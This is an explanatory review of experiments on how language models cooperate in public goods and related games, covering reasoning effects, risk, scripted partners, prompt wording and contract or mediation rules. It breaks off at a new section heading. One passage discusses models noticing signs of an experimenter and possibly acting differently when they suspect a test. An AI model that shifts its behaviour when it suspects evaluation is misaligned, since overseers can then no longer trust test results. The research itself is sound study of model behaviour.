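Varying how much GPT-4o reasons, while keeping the model and the payoffs the same, gives better evidence about the effect of reasoning than comparing separate models. In one example with five reasoning steps, the last step GPT-4o listed was to ensure its own self-interest, although the prompt had never told it to do so. GPT-4o seems to have added the usual game theory assumption that players are self-interested once it began to analyse the game.

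Other explanations remain possible. The option to contribute was always Option A, and Li and Shirado acknowledge that a model may favour an answer because of its position. If GPT-4o tends to pick the first option when it answers quickly, writing out steps could weaken that tendency, which would look like a loss of generosity. In the reflection test, being asked to answer again may suggest to a model that its first answer was wrong. Since 96% of first answers were to contribute, almost any change of mind would lower cooperation. A useful control would be to test a model that free-rides at first. If reflection made it contribute more, the cause would be the request to reconsider.

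The second experiment compared five pairs of models with 100 trials each.

| Without reasoning | Contributed | With reasoning | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same, with extended thinking | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B | 64% | The same, with extended thinking | 0% |

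The reasoning version contributed less in every pair, by 6 to 98 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 rarely contributed even without reasoning, although it contributed 14.3 of 20 tokens in the game with sanctions. Claude contributed in nearly every trial with reasoning switched on.

Li and Shirado also ran a dictator game, in which a player decides how many of 100 points to give to a partner who has none. The payoffs are hard to misunderstand, and the partner makes no choice, so the player has no reason to worry about being the only one to give. A drop in giving here is therefore more likely to reflect less generosity. GPT-4o gave 50% on average and o1 gave 42%. In this game, o1 kept everything in 16% of trials, compared with 80% in the public goods game. Most of its free-riding therefore seems to depend on something particular to the public goods game, such as a better grasp of the payoffs or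 an expectation that others will contribute little. Qwen3-30B, by contrast, went from giving exactly half to giving about 10% in the dictator game.

### Ten rounds with GPT-4o and o1

In a third experiment, Li and Shirado had groups of four, made up of GPT-4o, o1 or both, play the game for ten rounds without telling the models how many rounds there would be. They ran each combination 100 times. Throughout the game, groups of four GPT-4o players contributed almost every time, while groups of four o1 players contributed about 20% of the time. The reported earnings were 3,932 points for the GPT-4o groups and 740 for the o1 groups. These figures seem to be the extra points that contributions created for the group, which could reach 4,000 over ten rounds.

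o1's low contributions were not fixed. When it shared a group with GPT-4o, it contributed more as the rounds went on, and GPT-4o contributed less. Groups with two of each started at 57.5% and ended below 50%. Within these groups o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. By playing only with its own copies, o1 was meeting the partners least likely to draw contributions from it.

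Li and Shirado suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that the difference comes from training. Human feedback may teach models to give cooperative answers, while developers often build and test reasoning methods on tasks such as exams and board games, where success means beating others. This explanation does not by itself account for Claude, which had reasoning training and still contributed in 93% of trials.

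### A pool that pays nothing at first

*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* (2026) studies projects with an initial phase, when groups pay costs they can't recover, and a later phase, when the pool becomes profitable. It compares two small models, describing Qwen2.5-7B as strong at reasoning and Llama3-8B as more intuitive and strong at following instructions. Qwen tended to free-ride and its groups stayed stuck in the initial phase, while Llama's groups reached the profitable one.

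Free-riding isn't always the selfish choice in a game like this, though the title attributes it to rationality. Suppose four players must contribute 80 tokens in total before the pool returns anything, and three have already put in 20 each. The fourth player's 20 tokens would trigger returns for everyone, which could easily leave that player better off. If the other three have contributed nothing, the same 20 tokens are lost. The best choice depends on what a player expects from the others, so Qwen's groups may have failed because players expected too little from each other or planned poorly.

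Groups did much better when players could exchange specific numbers, but vague appeals to cooperate helped little. Groups containing both models were also more likely to get through the first phase. These results fit the idea that groups got stuck because players couldn't count on one another. Comparing the two models gives little evidence about the effect of reasoning training, because neither is a reasoning model like o1. They also come from different developers and differ in their training data and much else.

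### Switching reasoning on and off in one model

The same confounding affects most of the 2025 evidence. Li and Shirado assume that o1 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released within months of each other, share most of their training, but OpenAI has not published enough to check this. A cleaner test compares one model with its long reasoning turned on and off. Li and Shirado's pairs include two such models, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) adds two more. That study measured how often 25 models cooperated across ten games, including four prisoner's dilemmas and three public goods games, mostly over ten rounds with a known end.

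| Model | Measured in | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | One public goods decision | 64% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | One public goods decision | 99% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ten games | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ten games | 39.8% | 39.3% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning on in all four models, but for the last two the difference is well within the margin of error. Reasoning seems to have a very large effect on some models and almost none on others. However, Affonso's averages could hide opposite effects in different games, and the models wrote some visible reasoning even with the setting off. The description of the public goods games is also unclear. Read literally, it means the program multiplies total contributions by 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 and then shares them out, so contributing would make the group poorer.

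Which of the two DeepSeek models cooperates more depends on the game. In Li and Shirado's single decision, the reasoning model R1 cooperated less than V3, at 0% against 23%. Across Affonso's ten games, R1 cooperated more, at 36.6% against 31.0%. Non-reasoning models are not reliably cooperative. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94% of its tokens in the game with sanctions but cooperated only 19.9% of the time in Affonso's games, less than either DeepSeek model.

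Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximise its own points and found that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Kumar and colleagues found no effect of reasoning across their 41 models. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o3-mini even contributed more on average as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6 across three settings, although the last figure comes from a single run and payoffs fell at each step.

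### The kind of reasoning

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than whether it reasons. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four games, including a public goods game, for up to 500 rounds. Each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and the prompt told the models this and asked them to aim for high long-term rewards. A player could expect nearly 100 more rounds, so even a selfish one had good reason to keep its partners cooperating.

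The models wrote out their reasoning before each choice, and their behavior depended heavily on how many past rounds the prompt included. With no history, cooperation in the public goods game was close to zero. With the last two rounds included, most models cooperated much more. Longer histories then reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, while it stayed at 95% or above in the other ten. In the public goods game, for example, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate fell from 82.6% with two rounds of history to 45.8% with 80.

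When Liu and colleagues had the models answer without explicit reasoning, the decline was often smaller, which supports the idea that reasoning can undermine cooperation. They suggest that one player's occasional defection leads others to retaliate, and that a long history keeps the record of this in the prompt and stops players from trusting one another again. This explanation is quite different from a model working out that free-riding earns more. To test their explanation, they replaced the real history with invented records of cooperation while keeping the prompts the same length. Cooperation largely recovered, so prompt length could not have been the only cause.

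Where cooperation lasted, the models' reasoning contained more words about future benefits and fewer about past behavior and risk. To test whether such reasoning helps cause cooperation, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small model whose cooperation had declined in all four games, on examples of forward-looking reasoning about the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, the trained model cooperated more in every game, by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points. Its cooperation rate reached nearly 100% in three games, including two that were not in its training examples.

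Liu and colleagues chose the training examples for their style of reasoning, regardless of the final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may have learned to think about the future, or it may just have learned to cooperate and carried that over to other games. Training a second copy on examples that end in cooperation just as often but contain no reasoning about the future would help distinguish between these explanations.

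## Whether AI contributions respond to incentives and partners

A model that contributes a lot when playing with copies of itself may be responding to the payoffs and its partners' choices, or it may contribute about the same amount whatever the rules are. Self-play with one set of payoffs can't distinguish these possibilities.

Setting the multiplier to zero can separate generosity from habit or confusion. Every contributed token then disappears, so the player loses what it contributes and nobody benefits. Selfish and generous players should therefore both contribute nothing, and only a player that has a fixed habit or has misunderstood the rules will keep contributing. In experiments with people, replacing their partners with computers serves much the same purpose.

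### Early tests with a changed multiplier

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, ran this test on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Ten copies played 20 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 2, so each contributed token returned 0.2 tokens to every member. GPT-3.5 contributed similar amounts whatever the return, even when it was zero. The researchers concluded that the model didn't understand the rules. *MAgIC* (2023) similarly found that other models of that period did not contribute more as the multiplier rose from 1 to 3.

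A model can ignore incentives whether it contributes a little or a lot. Huang and colleagues score models by how close they come to contributing nothing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got a perfect 100 while the latest version of GPT-3.5 got 38.9. But a model that contributed nothing in every game, even one where contributing would earn it more, would also score 100. To show that a model follows the incentives, an experimenter needs at least one condition in which it should contribute and one in which it shouldn't.

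### The collective-risk game

Huynh and colleagues built a much larger test around a game with this property. In their collective-risk game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately contributes 0, 2 or 4 units and then sees what the others contributed. There is no multiplier, and contributions are not returned. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, all players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a lottery takes everyone's remaining money with probability p, the risk. The researchers define the fair share as an equal split of the target, which is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

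If all six players contribute the fair share, each keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p, which is worth 40 × (1 − p) on average. The two are equal when

> 40 × (1 − p) = 20, so p = 1/2

At a risk of 0.1, contributing nothing leaves each player with an average of 36 units, so the group does better by missing the target. That average falls to 4 when the risk is 0.9, and the group then does better by reaching the target.

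A selfish player whose five partners contribute 20 each faces the same comparison. The pool will hold 100 units without this player, who can either add 20 and keep 20 for certain, or add nothing and keep 40 with probability 1 − p. If the risk p is above one half, even a selfish player should contribute if the others do. If it is below one half, a selfish player should contribute nothing, and the group does best if nobody contributes. In the linear game, by contrast, contributing always helps the group and always lowers the player's own payoff.

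Universal free-riding is still an equilibrium at every risk below 1. One player can add at most 40 of the 120 units, so a player who expects the others to contribute nothing does best by contributing nothing too. The break-even point therefore shows what is best for the group but doesn't predict what each player will do.

### Contributions at different levels of risk

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models, mostly small or fast versions that companies might deploy in large numbers. In self-play, each model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels from 0 to 1. The table shows average contributions at three of these levels. The last two columns cover all 11 levels, and the payoff lost is measured against the best average payoff available at each level.

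| Model | Risk 0 | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.9 | Groups reaching the target | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | – | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |

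Four models contributed close to the fair share at every risk level above zero. People responded more to the level of risk. In the original 2008 experiment by Milinski and colleagues, which used the same rules, human groups reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1.

A model that contributes the same amount at every risk level above zero may have been very cautious rather than ignoring the stakes. A player might prefer 20 units for certain to a 90% chance of 40, which is very cautious but not absurd. In the standard economic model of risk aversion, this preference requires a coefficient of at least 0.85, where a coefficient of 1 means that every doubling of a player's money is worth the same to them.

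At zero risk, every copy of Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Grok contributed something, even though nobody could lose their savings and the units helped no one. Neither caution nor concern for the others can explain these contributions. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing at zero risk and its usual 20 at a risk of 0.1, so its contributions depended on whether there was any risk, but little on how large the risk was.

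The success rates are misleading too. Gemini and Grok reached the target in every game, but Grok's pool typically reached the target of 120 units around round seven, and each copy then contributed another 13 units on average. Across all the games, each Grok copy could expect to keep only 5 units. Qwen contributed 2 units in 99% of its decisions in the first nine rounds, but 95% of its copies contributed nothing in the tenth. Every Qwen group would have reached the target if each copy had repeated its previous move.

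### Correct answers and unchanged play

Misunderstanding the rules is a less likely explanation here than it was for GPT-3.5. In 150 further games, Huynh and colleagues questioned one player in rounds 1, 5 and 10, using separate calls so that the answers couldn't affect the game. All five models answered all 3,600 questions about the rules correctly, though most questions only required copying a number from the prompt.

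A harder question was whether a player ends up with more money on average by contributing 2 units every round and reaching the target or by contributing nothing and missing it. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. At a risk of 0.1, in rounds 1 and 5, the three models answered that contributing nothing pays more 97% of the time. The same players contributed an average of 20.1 units at that risk and 20.3 at 0.9.

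Qwen's answer at every risk level was that contributing nothing pays more, but this is wrong at 0.9. The player it was answering for contributed exactly 18 units in each of those games.

These answers show that asking a model about the payoffs is a poor way to predict how it will play. But that doesn't mean the models knew the best move and declined to make it. The question sets out two complete outcomes for the group, while a player in the game has to guess how five others will behave. A very cautious player could also answer correctly about averages and still prefer the certain 20 units. The researchers didn't ask the question at zero risk, where the gap between answers and play would be hardest to excuse.

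### Scripted partners

To test how the models respond to others, Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five partners that followed a fixed rule. In some games the partners always contributed 0, so the group could not reach the target. In others they always contributed 4, so the group would reach it without the model's help. A player who knew this should contribute nothing in both cases, but the model wasn't told that its partners were scripted, so early contributions might be a reasonable attempt to encourage them or to find out how they play.

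This excuse no longer applies once the outcome is settled. Partners who always contribute 4 add a total of 20 units a round, so the pool reaches 120 after six rounds at the latest. With partners who always contribute 0, the target is almost always out of reach after six rounds, even if all six players contributed the maximum from then on. The table shows each model's average contribution, in units, before and after that point.

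| Model | Before, partners give 4 | Before, partners give 0 | After, partners give 4 | After, partners give 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2 | 7.7 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.9 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3 | 17.8 | 8.1 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.7 | 19.6 | 16.2 | 11.1 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost entirely stopped contributing when their contributions could no longer matter, so they were clearly keeping track of the game. Qwen and Grok kept contributing. This may be partly due to arithmetic errors, because the prompt did not show the running total.

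For all the models except Grok, partner type explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions, while risk explained at most 5%, even counting its interaction with partner type. For a player making the best response in the same games, risk would explain half of the variation. These models respond much more to their partners than to risk, and a test that varied only one of the two would not have shown this difference.

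Results with scripted partners also help explain why Qwen contributed nothing in the last round. In self-play, a copy that expected the others to contribute nothing in round ten was right to do the same, because the pool was usually 12 units short and one player can add only 4. But Qwen also contributed nothing in round ten when its five partners had contributed 2 units in every earlier round. Contributing 2 more units would have secured its remaining 20. Instead, it kept 22 units that it might lose, with an expected value of 2.2 when the risk of loss was 0.9 and 19.8 even when the risk was 0.1. Free-riding in the last round is the selfish choice in a linear game, and Qwen seems to have done it in a game where it lowered its own expected earnings.

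### Groups of two models

Huynh and colleagues also ran 1,500 games in which two models shared the six seats. Everyone in a group faces the same pool and the same lottery, so a player who contributes less than the others can expect to earn more than they do, whether or not the group succeeds. Grok contributed the most and earned less than every other model it played with.

A group that contributes exactly enough to reach the target will miss it if one player gives less than expected. Groups of six Gemini players never missed the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. If the five Gemini players contribute exactly 100 units and Qwen skips its last contribution, the pool stops at 118. Groups of Claude or Grok players usually contributed a little or a lot more than they needed to, so they could absorb the shortfall. Most models contributed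 less beside generous partners. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units on average beside five Grok players, about half of what it contributed among copies of itself.

The researchers then used the measured payoffs to simulate what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned more. When the whole population was a single group of six, this switching favored Qwen, which tended to contribute less than its partners. At a risk of 0.9, groups chosen this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, switching favored Gemini at risks of 0.5 and 0.9. Qwen's advantage over its partners mattered less there because groups that included it often failed.

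### Contributions that do not fall

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether language models reproduce the usual human decline in contributions in the linear game. He used the four-player game from the 16-city punishment study. All the models came from the Qwen 2.5 family, which is now well out of date, but using one family let him vary one thing at a time. He tested every combination of six model sizes, five levels of output randomness, two levels of numerical precision, three wordings, and versions with and without training to follow instructions. He ran each of these 360 settings with 24 groups.

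In the human comparison data, from St. Gallen in Switzerland, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose on average at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. They fell in only a few settings, all of which used one small model with a competitive wording, and the steepest fall was 0.63 tokens per round. Training to follow instructions had the largest effect on the first contribution, which it raised. Numerical precision made no measurable difference.

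Teo also told the models what the other three players would contribute and recorded the models' own contributions, much as in the strategy method. For each extra token from the others, the smallest of the three models he tested added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens and the largest added 0.47 to 0.70, which is close to the range for human conditional cooperators. He concludes that the models recognise the type of game, choose a strategy for it and don't change that strategy over the rounds.

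Flat contributions in self-play don't quite establish that a model ignores its partners. Suppose a model contributes 3.6 tokens when the others contribute nothing, and 0.55 more for each token they contribute on average. If four copies start at 8 tokens, each responds to the others' 8 by contributing 3.6 + 0.55 × 8 = 8. Contributions stay flat even though every copy is reacting to its partners. Contributions in human groups decline partly because some members free-ride and others contribute less than the others' average, and a group of copies may contain neither type. A better test would be to place the model with scripted partners whose contributions fall round by round.

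Punishment also affected the models differently from people. In the human results Teo cites, it raised final-round contributions from 3.0 tokens to 15.2, but the models' contributions were between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens lower with punishment than without it. Three of the six model sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, while the largest did the reverse. Being punished in one round barely predicted punishing others in the next, so there was almost no sign of revenge.

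These results are less certain than the finding that contributions stayed flat. The program counted every reply it couldn't read as a decision not to punish, so it may have missed some punishments of free-riders. How strongly the models targeted high contributors also varied a good deal with the wording, and Teo treats this targeting as a finding that needs replication.

### The last round

Selfish players who know which round is the last should contribute nothing in it, and people usually contribute less than in earlier rounds. Teo's models did neither. When he added a line saying that this was the final round, the largest model contributed its usual amount at four of the five levels of randomness. It did, however, contribute 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another than when the game had a fixed length. Theory allows for this increase, but a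 model could also contribute more because it associates open-ended games with cooperation, without reasoning about the incentives.

Affonso found a last-round collapse in some much stronger models. These figures come from ten-round games whose length the models knew:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% |
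| GPT-5 Nano | below 2.7% | below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than 54% of the time in round nine, and then stopped completely. Gemini 3.1 Pro also dropped to zero. Teo suggests that his own models were too small to reason backwards from the end. He describes the collapse as general among Affonso's models, but Claude Opus 4.6, which is at least as capable as many of the others, still cooperated in most of its last rounds. Size therefore can't be the whole explanation.

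Affonso interprets this as a sign that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but allows that Claude may just not be inclined to reason backwards. A simpler explanation of the decline is that Claude was responding to its partners. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against scripted strategies, some of which always defect or retaliate. Across all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. If about 59% of its partners cooperated in round nine, these rates alone would produce 57% cooperation in round ten. Claude may therefore have treated the last round like any other. Gemini 3 Pro can't have done so, because it normally cooperated 77.5% of the time after its partner had cooperated.

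The scripted partners also make it harder to compare the models' overall cooperation rates, which range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another as well as the scripts, while the strongest models played only the scripts. This difference explains little of GPT-5 Nano's low rate, since it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after a partner had cooperated. It could explain more of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's cheaper and stronger models, because a model that mirrors its partners will look less cooperative among defectors. The strongest models also played each combination of game and partner only once.

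Models from the same company can cooperate at very different rates even when they have the same partners. Among the sixteen models, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, while Google's Flash 2.0 cooperated 8.3% of the time and Flash 3 56.8%. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence of how its successor will behave.

### Wording and stated goals

The ordinary prompt in the collective-risk game gives a model reasons to contribute besides the payoffs. It calls the pool a "climate account" and the loss a disaster, says the total must reach the target, and hints twice at an equal split. Huynh and colleagues wrote a neutral version that keeps the hints but removes the climate story, the name of the game and the word "must". A third version adds an opening paragraph to the neutral one, telling the model that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash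 payoff".

| Model | Risk 0, ordinary | Risk 0, neutral | Risk 0, goal stated | Risk 0.1, goal stated | Risk 0.9, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

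Neutral wording changed little. Stating the goal nearly eliminated Claude's and Gemini's contributions at zero risk, so both models could work out that contributing was pointless. They contributed anyway under the other prompts, perhaps because they thought the task was to fill the pool. But at a risk of 0.1, both still contributed about 20 units with the goal stated, when contributing nothing would have been worth 36 on average. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to the fair share at high risk, which is roughly the best strategy given the payoffs.

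The researchers tested only one phrasing of the goal, and only in self-play. They also didn't test a version in which only the group's total payoff mattered, so the change could come from having any clear goal, rather than from having a selfish one.

Smaller edits could matter just as much. Deleting the two hints about an equal split raised Qwen's average contribution at risks of 0.1 and 0.9 from 18.4 units to 34.7. Its groups then always reached the target, but each player's expected payoff fell by about half, from 10.8 to 5.2 units, because players contributed far more than they needed to. A rewording that kept every rule and hint cut Grok's contribution from 35.1 units to 20.6, so anyone who had used only that version would have described Grok as a fair-share player.

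Weaker models don't always respond to a stated goal as intended. Teo's competitive prompt, which told the models to maximise their own earnings, had no significant effect on first-round contributions on average across the 360 settings. The larger models contributed less with this prompt, but the smaller ones contributed more. The selfish instructions that Tewolde and colleagues give every model may therefore affect some models very differently from others.

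Labels also affected contributions, but inconsistently. Teo gave the same costly sanction four names. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 5.9 tokens in the final round when the prompt called the sanction "points" and 10.7 when the prompt called it "punishment". The four names ranked differently for models of other sizes.

### Recognising the game, the test or a copy

Public goods games appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model may repeat what it has read about them. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), two players choose how much of $100 to put in a "public pot". The prompt never names the game, but one model called it a classic scenario known as a public goods game. The model recognised the game without fully working out the payoffs. It contributed $20 and gave as a reason for holding back that contributing doesn't directly increase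 its share. This is slightly wrong, because with two players and a multiplier of 1.3, each dollar contributed returns 65 cents to the contributor.

Huang and colleagues varied the settings of their games partly because the standard versions were probably in the training data. This was sensible, but it can't remove the influence of a familiar type of game. Removing the game's name isn't enough either, as the reply about the public pot shows. In the collective-risk game, most models contributed about the same whether or not the prompt named it. They may have recognised the game without its name, or the name may not have affected their contributions.

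Models can also react to signs of an experimenter. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, repeated the rules to the models in every round. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on this, and once inferred that "the human" wanted it to reconsider its strategy. Its written reasons mention a human in 35 rounds and a reminder in 41, a tiny share of the total. All of these rounds were in games where it had been told its opponent's name. However, a model could act on a suspicion without mentioning it. None of these experiments compared models that believed the stakes were real with models that believed they were in a test, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

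Long and Teplica mainly studied whether a model plays differently when told that its partner is a copy of itself. In each game, two models played 20 rounds. Each received 10 points per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. The prompt called the opponent "another AI agent" in half of the games and falsely gave it the model's own name in the other half. The prompts also told each model to put the collective first or to put itself first, or gave no such instruction.

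A selfish player might contribute when playing a copy of itself because it expects both to choose alike. This could explain some of the first results, in which telling models that their opponent was a copy raised contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points when both had selfish instructions. It can't explain why the same information lowered contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points when both had collective instructions. The models rarely mentioned playing against themselves, so their written reasons don't show whether they expected a copy to choose as they did.

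The effect also varied between experiments. In a second experiment, the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasons. With selfish instructions on both sides, the changes shrank to between −0.6 and +0.5 points. Several of the changes in their table reverse direction, although Long and Teplica say that the pattern largely carried over in a weaker form. In a third experiment, four real copies played together. Claude Sonnet 4 with collective instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told that the others were copies, whereas it had contributed less in the first experiment. A partner's identity can clearly affect contributions, but the direction of the effect is not yet known.

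### Controls for future experiments

An experimenter who wants to know why a model contributes should run the same game with at least three multipliers. With four players and 20 tokens each, multipliers of 0, 1.6 and 5 would distinguish three simple types in a single round:

| Player | Multiplier 0 | Multiplier 1.6 | Multiplier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about its own payoff | 0 | 0 | 20 |
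| Cares equally about everyone's payoff | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Always contributes half | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When the multiplier is above the group size, contributing is the selfish choice, so including this condition keeps a model that always free-rides from being mistaken for a careful reasoner.

The other controls deal with explanations that the multiplier can't rule out:

- **Partners.** Use scripted partners that contribute everything, contribute nothing or gradually contribute less, as well as copies of the model. Give every model the same ones.
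- **Arithmetic.** Show the running totals in some games, and ask about the payoffs in separate calls, including the case in which contributing is pointless.
- **The ending.** Compare a known last round with an unknown one, and check what the partners did just before it.
- **Goals.** Run the game with no stated goal, with the player's own payoff as the goal and with the group's payoff as the goal.
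- **Wording.** Use several versions that keep the rules the same, and report the range of results as well as the average.
- **Identity.** Keep the description of the partners fixed, or vary it deliberately, because calling them copies can change contributions by several points.

Testing every combination of three multipliers, four kinds of partner, three goals and three wordings would take 108 conditions, or 1,080 games per model at ten games each. An experimenter with a smaller budget could start with the zero multiplier, because if a model still contributes there, its contributions in the ordinary game need some explanation other than generosity.

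## Mixed groups of AI models under different rules

An experimenter can get a group to contribute more by changing the players, for example through training, or by keeping the players and changing the rules. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues kept the same six language models and compared four kinds of rules that can make cooperation serve a player's own interest. They put the models together in every combination and told each one to maximise its own points. In a public goods game, the models contributed almost nothing without such rules and nearly nine-tenths of their tokens with contracts.

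### Four dilemmas and almost no cooperation

CoopEval's public goods game has three players. Each has one token, worth 1 point, and either contributes it or keeps it. The multiplier is 1.5, so each contributed token gives every player half a point.

| Others who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

A player who keeps the token earns half a point more in every row, but each player earns 1.5 points if all three contribute and only 1 if nobody does.

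The other three dilemmas each have two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5, and each does best by slightly undercutting the other, which drives both down to $2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. The prompts don't name any of the games, and they label the actions A0 and A1.

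The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each combination played three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. Developers have since released stronger models.

In a single round with no extra rules, every model except GPT-4o, reasoning or not, defected almost all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in the other dilemmas and contributed in about 20% of its public goods games. The average payoff in the public goods game was 1.017 points, which corresponds to a contribution rate of 3.4%. GPT-4o alone could account for nearly all of these contributions, since one model in six contributing a fifth of the time gives an average of 3.3%.

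GPT-4o's contributions are poor evidence of generosity. In some cases it determined that one action was always better, then gave the other action some probability anyway to "stay unpredictable". It earned 0.93 points per game, while the other models earned about 1.03.

### How each rule can make contributing pay

Each of the four rules gives a selfish player a reason to contribute, provided the others respond in the right way. None of the rules prevents free-riding or adds points to the game.

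In the repeated game, the same three players meet every round, so they can use a trigger strategy and stop contributing once someone free-rides. The models receive only the last three rounds of history, but that is enough to deter a selfish player. A free-rider gains half a point immediately but, with an 80% chance of another round each time, can expect to lose 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51), or about 0.98 points, over the next three rounds. The program actually always runs 15 rounds and gives later rounds less weight to reflect the chance that the game would have ended by then.

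With reputation, players get new partners every round but can see how those partners behaved before. Contributing can then pay if everyone follows three rules:

1. All players start in good standing.
2. A player contributes if both partners are in good standing, and otherwise keeps the token.
3. A player who keeps the token when both partners are in good standing loses their own good standing permanently.

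A free-rider again gains half a point once and then loses half a point in every later round, this time because new partners refuse to contribute. The third rule lets players withhold their token from a known free-rider without damaging their own reputation. But players can apply it only if they know both what a partner did and whom the partner was playing with.

CoopEval tests two versions of reputation. The simpler one shows only each partner's own recent games, and the other shows additional history. In the simpler version, players could follow a rule of contributing only if every earlier round they can see had full contributions. This rule also deters free-riding, but a single free-rider spoils the records of two innocent partners.

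With mediation, players can hand their decision to a program, the mediator, which counts how many players have delegated and makes the same choice for all who did. In a three-player game, for example, it might contribute for everyone if all three delegate, and contribute nothing if fewer do.

| What the other two do | Payoff for delegating | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Both delegate | 1.5 | 1 |
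| One delegates, one keeps | 1 | 1 |
| Both keep | 1 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than keeping the token, and it is better when both other players delegate. This would not hold if the mediator contributed for anyone who delegated, because a player could then keep their own token and earn 2 points while the mediator contributed for the other two.

A contract transfers points between players based on their actions, and it takes effect only if all three players sign. For example, it could give each contributor 1 point by taking half a point from each of the other two players.

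| Others who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

Once everyone has signed the contract, contributing earns a player half a point more than not contributing, whatever the others do, so the dilemma disappears. Players also have a selfish reason to sign, because they can expect 1.5 points with the contract and 1 without it. Under the other three rules, contributing in a single round still leaves a player half a point worse off. Players contribute under these rules because doing so affects later rounds, or because the mediator contributes only when everyone delegates.

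The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one and voted for every proposal it approved of. The program chose the proposal with the most votes and broke ties at random.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four rules if the chance of another round is high enough and players can see enough history, but universal free-riding is still an equilibrium.

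### How well the models used the rules

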